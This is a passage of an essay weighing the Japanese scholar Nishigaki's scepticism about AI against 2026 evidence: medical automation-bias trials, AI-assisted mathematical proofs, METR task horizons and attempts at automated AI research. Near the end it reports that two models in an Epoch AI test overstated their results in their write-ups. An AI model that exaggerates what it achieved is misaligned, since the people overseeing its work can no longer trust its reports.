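Nishigaki did not want people to give up AI, but he wanted engineers to build an intelligence amplifier (IA), a machine that strengthens human judgment instead of replacing it. The idea goes back to the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who wrote about amplifying intelligence in the 1950s. In the 2016 book, Nishigaki combined it with collective knowledge. Computers would help gather and organise what many people know, and experts would contribute knowledge the public lacks.

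There is a mathematical reason to expect something from the pooling of knowledge. The social scientist Scott Page popularised an identity that holds for any set of numerical guesses:

(error of the average guess)² = average of the individual squared errors − variance of the guesses

Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. Their average guess is 105, so the group's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. Subtracting the variance of the guesses, 350, gives the group's 25. The group does far better than its typical member because some guesses are too low and others too high, so the errors largely cancel out.

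The same identity shows that over-trust can do harm that no single user can see. If all three people consult one AI whose answer is 120, and each moves halfway towards it, their guesses become 100, 115 and 122.5. The average individual squared error falls from 375 to about 244, so the advice helps them on the whole. But the variance drops to 87.5, and the group's squared error rises from 25 to about 156. A tool that improves individual judgment can therefore damage collective judgment if everybody uses the same one. An amplifier of the kind Nishigaki wanted would have to preserve people's differences, for example by collecting their opinions before showing them the machine's.

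Averaging works only if there is a right answer to approach. Many public decisions involve a conflict of values, and for these Nishigaki relied on discussion. He told JST that his 2014 book on justice had proposed using dialogue to balance the utilitarian pursuit of the whole community's good with the liberal protection of each member's basic rights. For instance, a hospital's program for allocating beds might save the most lives by always turning away patients with a certain disability. Under his proposal, people would first decide which rights the program must respect, and the program would then calculate the best allocation within those limits.

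He described the final goal as setting standards of justice, safety and profit "algorithmically", by connecting AI's decisions with social science and public philosophy. This gives machines a surprisingly large role for someone so worried about oracles. The plan is consistent with that worry if people can reopen the discussion whenever they dislike the results. But once a standard is inside a program, officials may apply it for years without remembering that anyone chose it. Ema Arisa, a researcher on technology and society, raised this danger in the same conversation, saying people might not even notice they had stopped questioning.

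Kokuryo Jiro, who headed the research programme that Nishigaki advised, offered another view in a JST booklet. He rejected the choice between leaving decisions to humans and handing them to machines. He imagined people and machines forming a new kind of joint agent, and suggested that machines might act on standards of virtue as well as rationality. This idea describes how many people work with AI better than a strict division of labour does. It also makes Nishigaki's question about responsibility harder, because a court cannot fine or imprison the machine in a joint agent. Kokuryo accepted that a good outcome would take work on the rules for using machines and on people's understanding of them.

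### Two conditions for practical AI

In *The Conditions for Feasible AI Technology*, Nishigaki (2019) turned the warning into requirements. The first, a technical one, was that engineers need a maintenance technology to deal with errors, which current AI will make with some probability because it works by statistics. Ordinary software maintenance begins with a fault that a programmer can find and correct, but a trained network may be working as designed when it misreads an image, and retraining it to fix one mistake can cause others. Maintenance in Nishigaki's sense would have to continue for as long as the system was in use.

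His second condition was an education reform in which schools would teach the social and living kinds of information in his theory as well as the mechanical kind that computers handle. Otherwise, he argued, people who trust too much in the autonomy of AI will be reduced to mechanical data in an oppressive society. He also predicted that the boom would soon fade unless both conditions were met. It did not fade, although neither had clearly been met, which suggests that a technology can spread widely before society is ready to use it well.

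Language models tend to guess when they do not know a fact, which shows why the first condition matters. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In the firm's published results, some leading models gave a wrong answer on more than half of these questions.

This rate is easy to misread. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest gives five wrong answers, not fifty. But those five look like the correct answers, whereas when a model declines to answer, the user knows to look elsewhere. The test doesn't involve users, so it can't show how many would believe a wrong answer.

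### Do people trust machines too much?

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in a controlled experiment. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT available. A randomly chosen half received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. The doctors with unaltered advice scored about 85%, and the others scored about 73%.

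This is good evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors, but the comparison is with doctors who had sound advice, so part of the gap may come from the help that sound advice gave. The result is awkward for Nishigaki's second condition, because every participant had completed 20 hours of AI training. He had a deeper change in mind than a short course, but the trial suggests that education alone will not remove over-trust.

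Experience offers some protection against deferring to a mistaken machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with the help of what they believed was an AI system. When its suggestion was correct, inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly and very experienced readers about 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20% and 46%. Even the experts deferred to it in many cases that they would probably have judged correctly alone. If hospitals let AI do the routine reading from which young radiologists learn, fewer radiologists may gain the experience that helps them catch its mistakes.

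Distrust also has drawbacks. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work on difficult cases with or without GPT-4 alongside their usual reference materials. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed good answers, but either way they gained almost nothing from a strong amplifier. Nishigaki's alternative therefore needs more than a capable machine and a human in charge.

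### When the machine does better

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a June 2025 preprint by Nori and colleagues at Microsoft AI, found a much wider gap between machine and doctor. They tested their system, MAI-DxO, and a group of physicians on simulated consultations built from difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where both had to ask questions and order tests as they went. The system was right in up to 85.5% of cases and the physicians in about 20%, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, books or AI.

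The study compares the machine with doctors, so it supports replacing them at diagnosis but provides little evidence about amplification. Relying on a system that is right far more often than the alternative is not over-trust, although the gap would probably be smaller in a hospital, where doctors can look things up and consult colleagues. Nishigaki's concern about responsibility remains, since simulated patients cannot sue or ask for an explanation. But anyone who wants humans to make the final decision must now consider the harm to patients when those decisions are worse.

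The best evidence for amplification comes from breast screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, 2026), Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each woman's images, as is standard in much of Europe. In the AI group, software scored the images for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

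These radiologists used the same kind of tool that misled the readers in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and did better with it. The two findings are compatible, because a person can trust a machine too much in particular cases and still gain from it on average. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong suggestions to see what readers would do, while in Sweden the software's errors were presumably rare enough for its help to outweigh them.

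The trial also blurs Nishigaki's distinction between amplifying people and replacing them. A radiologist still read every image, but for most women the software replaced the second reader, and interim results showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. Its scores also determined which women's images a second radiologist would read. If the software gives a low score to a woman with cancer and the single radiologist misses the tumour, that radiologist will have to answer for the mistake, but it is less clear who should answer for the lack of a second reading.

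## How does the argument fare against AI since 2016?

The medical trials are relevant to Nishigaki's advice about using machines. The hardest tests of his claims about what machines cannot do came in 2026, above all in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it and the solution to an open problem can't be copied from old data.

### Three open problems

In *AI原論* (2018), Nishigaki argued that machines calculate from a model of past data, so they cannot produce anything wholly new. Between May and December 2026, AI settled three questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades.

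In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. If 100 points form a square grid with a spacing of one unit, 180 pairs are. In a large grid, a spacing of one fifth of a unit gives more pairs. Each point away from the edge then has twelve others at distance one instead of four, because three steps across and four steps up take you as far as five steps along a row. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a well-chosen grid.

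An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*). In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the journalist Williams (2026) wrote that this was the first time a language model had resolved even a "somewhat famous" problem.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. Riemann guessed that, apart from known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is ½. If he was right, this tightly limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. For example, it implies that a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a trillion (about 37.6 billion) is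 off by no more than about 1.1 million.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. He chose the approach, which descends from one Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for certain curves. It relies on counting zeros. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeated ones, so if it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, N is at most D/m. A large m gives a tight bound, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero.

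Work on a simplified case led Alpöge and Claude to theta lifts, constructions that can imitate one. Claude then suggested chaining about √X of them to handle the numbers up to X, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics that followed. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

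Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified it as correct. To check that it proved the right statement, they used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the expert-vetted version of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written programs checked the proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

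In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Rubinstein (2026) checked all 175,187 files himself and found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. Human understanding of the proof lags behind the computer check. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, a 265-page working draft, derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements that it does not yet prove in full.

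On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about linear operators, rules that turn one vector into another while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex space of finite dimension two or more, every such operator sends some line into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, the kind used in quantum mechanics, similarly sends some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. The answer is no, because the paper constructs an operator with no such subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a 2026 post on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and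 a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Nishigaki could reply that a proof is never wholly new in his sense because it follows from existing axioms. A program that listed all strings in order of length would eventually reach any proof. But an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of only 100 characters, so the difficulty is finding the proof. The reply would also mean that Euclid produced nothing new, just like Claude, so the standard would no longer separate humans from machines.

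The mathematician Terence Tao offered a more useful standard in a March 2026 interview that Williams cites. He said that mathematicians prize problems like Riemann's partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The evidence that the proof meets this standard is favourable but incomplete. Alpöge says the proof draws together ideas from across number theory, but Williams thinks it is still too long and rough to tell whether those ideas will be useful elsewhere.

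The Riemann proof could also be seen as a success for Nishigaki's intelligence amplifier, since a person chose the problem and the approach. That reading fits the invariant subspace paper less well, and it doesn't fully fit Alpöge's case either, because it wasn't his own judgment that established that the later steps were right. Still, none of this shows that the problem was beyond people. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival draft of more than 900 pages without AI, though Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it needs a lot more work.

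The proofs fit Nishigaki's theory of information, under which a machine's output can give people new meanings, but his 2018 argument about novelty fails for mathematics. It may hold elsewhere, because a living thing's surroundings change, unlike axioms.

### One network, many tasks

AlphaGo could only play Go. In 2018 Nishigaki denied that such special-purpose programs, even linked through the cloud, would add up to a superhuman intelligence.

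Developers reached general ability by another route, training a single network on an enormous range of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The usual measure of error is Shannon's −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. If p is 1/8, the error is three bits, and if training raises p to 1/4, the error falls to two. Developers therefore built the most versatile machines so far by minimising the quantity that Nishigaki criticised for leaving out meaning. A network has to learn a good deal about how contracts, programs and proofs work to predict them well, and it can then help to write them.

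Further training on problems that a computer can mark strengthens whatever led the model to correct answers. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect its output to other programs, such as search engines, calculators and proof checkers. The model writes a command, the computer carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it finishes the job. This arrangement is close to the network Nishigaki considered, except that one general system directs the specialised ones.

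METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a job such a system can handle. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. METR's method is to fit a curve of this form to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

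A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so it can't reliably replace a person on them. If β were 1, it would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about seven hours. The tasks are also narrower than ordinary work. Williams suggests that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. But METR finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, which is some evidence against this.

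The success of one broad network does not strictly contradict an argument about linking narrow programs. But Nishigaki used that argument to rule out one way of reaching general ability, and developers have made considerable progress toward it in a different way.

### Is AI speeding up its own progress?

When Nishigaki rejected the Singularity in 2016, he also rejected the runaway acceleration that Kurzweil expected once machines improved machines. Steady doubling, however fast, would not be runaway acceleration, but the pace of doubling has increased. METR now estimates that the time horizons of AI models double about every 3.6months, compared with about every seven months in its March 2025 estimate. Companies also spent far more on computing over that period, and the figures alone cannot show how much AI itself contributed to the faster pace.

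The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann proof brings a runaway closer. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can test conclusively, including ways of making better AI. He adds that AI can't just have solved a famous problem that happened to suit it, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem.

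He is right that AI research is testable, but its tests are expensive. A computer can check a step in a proof by applying fixed rules, whereas testing a new training method requires training models with it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task, so part of the difficulty seems to be making an idea work.

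This was one method and a handful of models, so it cannot establish a general limit, but it gives Nishigaki's claim about novelty some support outside mathematics. The first two models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Lean's checkers would have rejected a proof that fell short of its claim, but here a person had to notice the exaggeration.

Google DeepMind's experience that month was similar. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that the laboratory had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

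Automating most of the coding can speed up a project only a little. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI cuts this to zero, the project runs about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7), because people still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

However, in an interview that came out on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). A measured index deserves more weight than an executive's remark, especially as he has a commercial interest in the laboratory's success. Both accounts could still be true if AI is doing a growing share of the work while each further improvement becomes harder to find, which would leave the overall pace much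 the same.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. DeepMind's October findings are a reason not to assume the same of every laboratory.

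Forecasters have lately underestimated AI progress. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven prize problems, and Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of it might come in 2050. Such misses are a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that runaway AI progress is impossible, including Nishigaki, but they are not evidence that it has begun.

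### Meaning, autonomy and mind

No test score can show whether a machine means anything by its output. In Nishigaki's terms, the Riemann proof is mechanical information until a mathematician reads it. The proof checkers fit this description, since they can verify millions of lines without understanding what a prime number is. Someone who thinks Claude understands number theory can point to its suggestion about theta lifts, and Nishigaki can call that a larger pattern, as he could with the yellowtail. More proofs would not end the disagreement, and neither would failures, since most people would fail Epoch AI's test and they have minds.

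Autonomy is easier to investigate, because Nishigaki defined it by how a system gets its rules. A company chooses a language model's training data and objective, and the weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so by his definition the model is heteronomous, however well it performs. Automated AI research would complicate this, because a model that devised its successor's training method would be setting the rule for how another machine's rules change. But Maturana and Varela's definition of life requires a system to maintain itself, which is different from designing a successor, so even a fully automated laboratory would not meet it merely by producing better models. Nishigaki would add that people started the process.

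By crediting the invariant subspace paper to Claude, Anthropic came close to presenting a machine as a thinking subject, a step towards the oracle that Nishigaki feared in 2018. Nobody had to trust the machine about this result, because proof checkers accepted a formal version of it. But few of the questions people ask AI have answers that can be checked this way.

### Nishigaki on generative AI

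Nishigaki took up these systems in *AI人類学* (May 2026), whose subtitle means "Super-ethics in the Age of Generative AI". Its publisher, Kodansha, describes the spread of conversational AI since late 2022 as irreversible and presents the book as a "third way" between simply affirming AI and simply rejecting it. That label alone is not evidence that Nishigaki's views changed, because in 2016 Nishigaki was already warning of traps while recommending intelligence amplifiers.

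Nishigaki's emphasis seems to have moved. Yamamoto introduced *AI原論* as an examination of what AI is, what it can and cannot do, and what its goals are. The National Diet Library's catalogue summary describes the new book as an inquiry into whether the explosive spread of systems like ChatGPT will bring humanity happiness. That question would remain even if AI could do everything its enthusiasts expect.

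The opening chapter, "The Arrival of the Brain-Type Computer", covers big data, deep learning, large language models and the "singularity hypothesis". Its title is surprising from someone who in 2018 criticised Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain, although it may refer only to networks loosely modelled on neurons. By calling the Singularity a hypothesis, Nishigaki treats it as unproven. The next chapter, on the causes of Japan's "digital defeat", returns to a concern that he traced to his own experience of the fifth-generation project. These headings contain no retraction, but they do not show that he still defends every argument he made in 2018.

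The e-book edition dates from 13 May 2026, a week before OpenAI announced the unit distance result, so the book could not have covered any of the three proofs.
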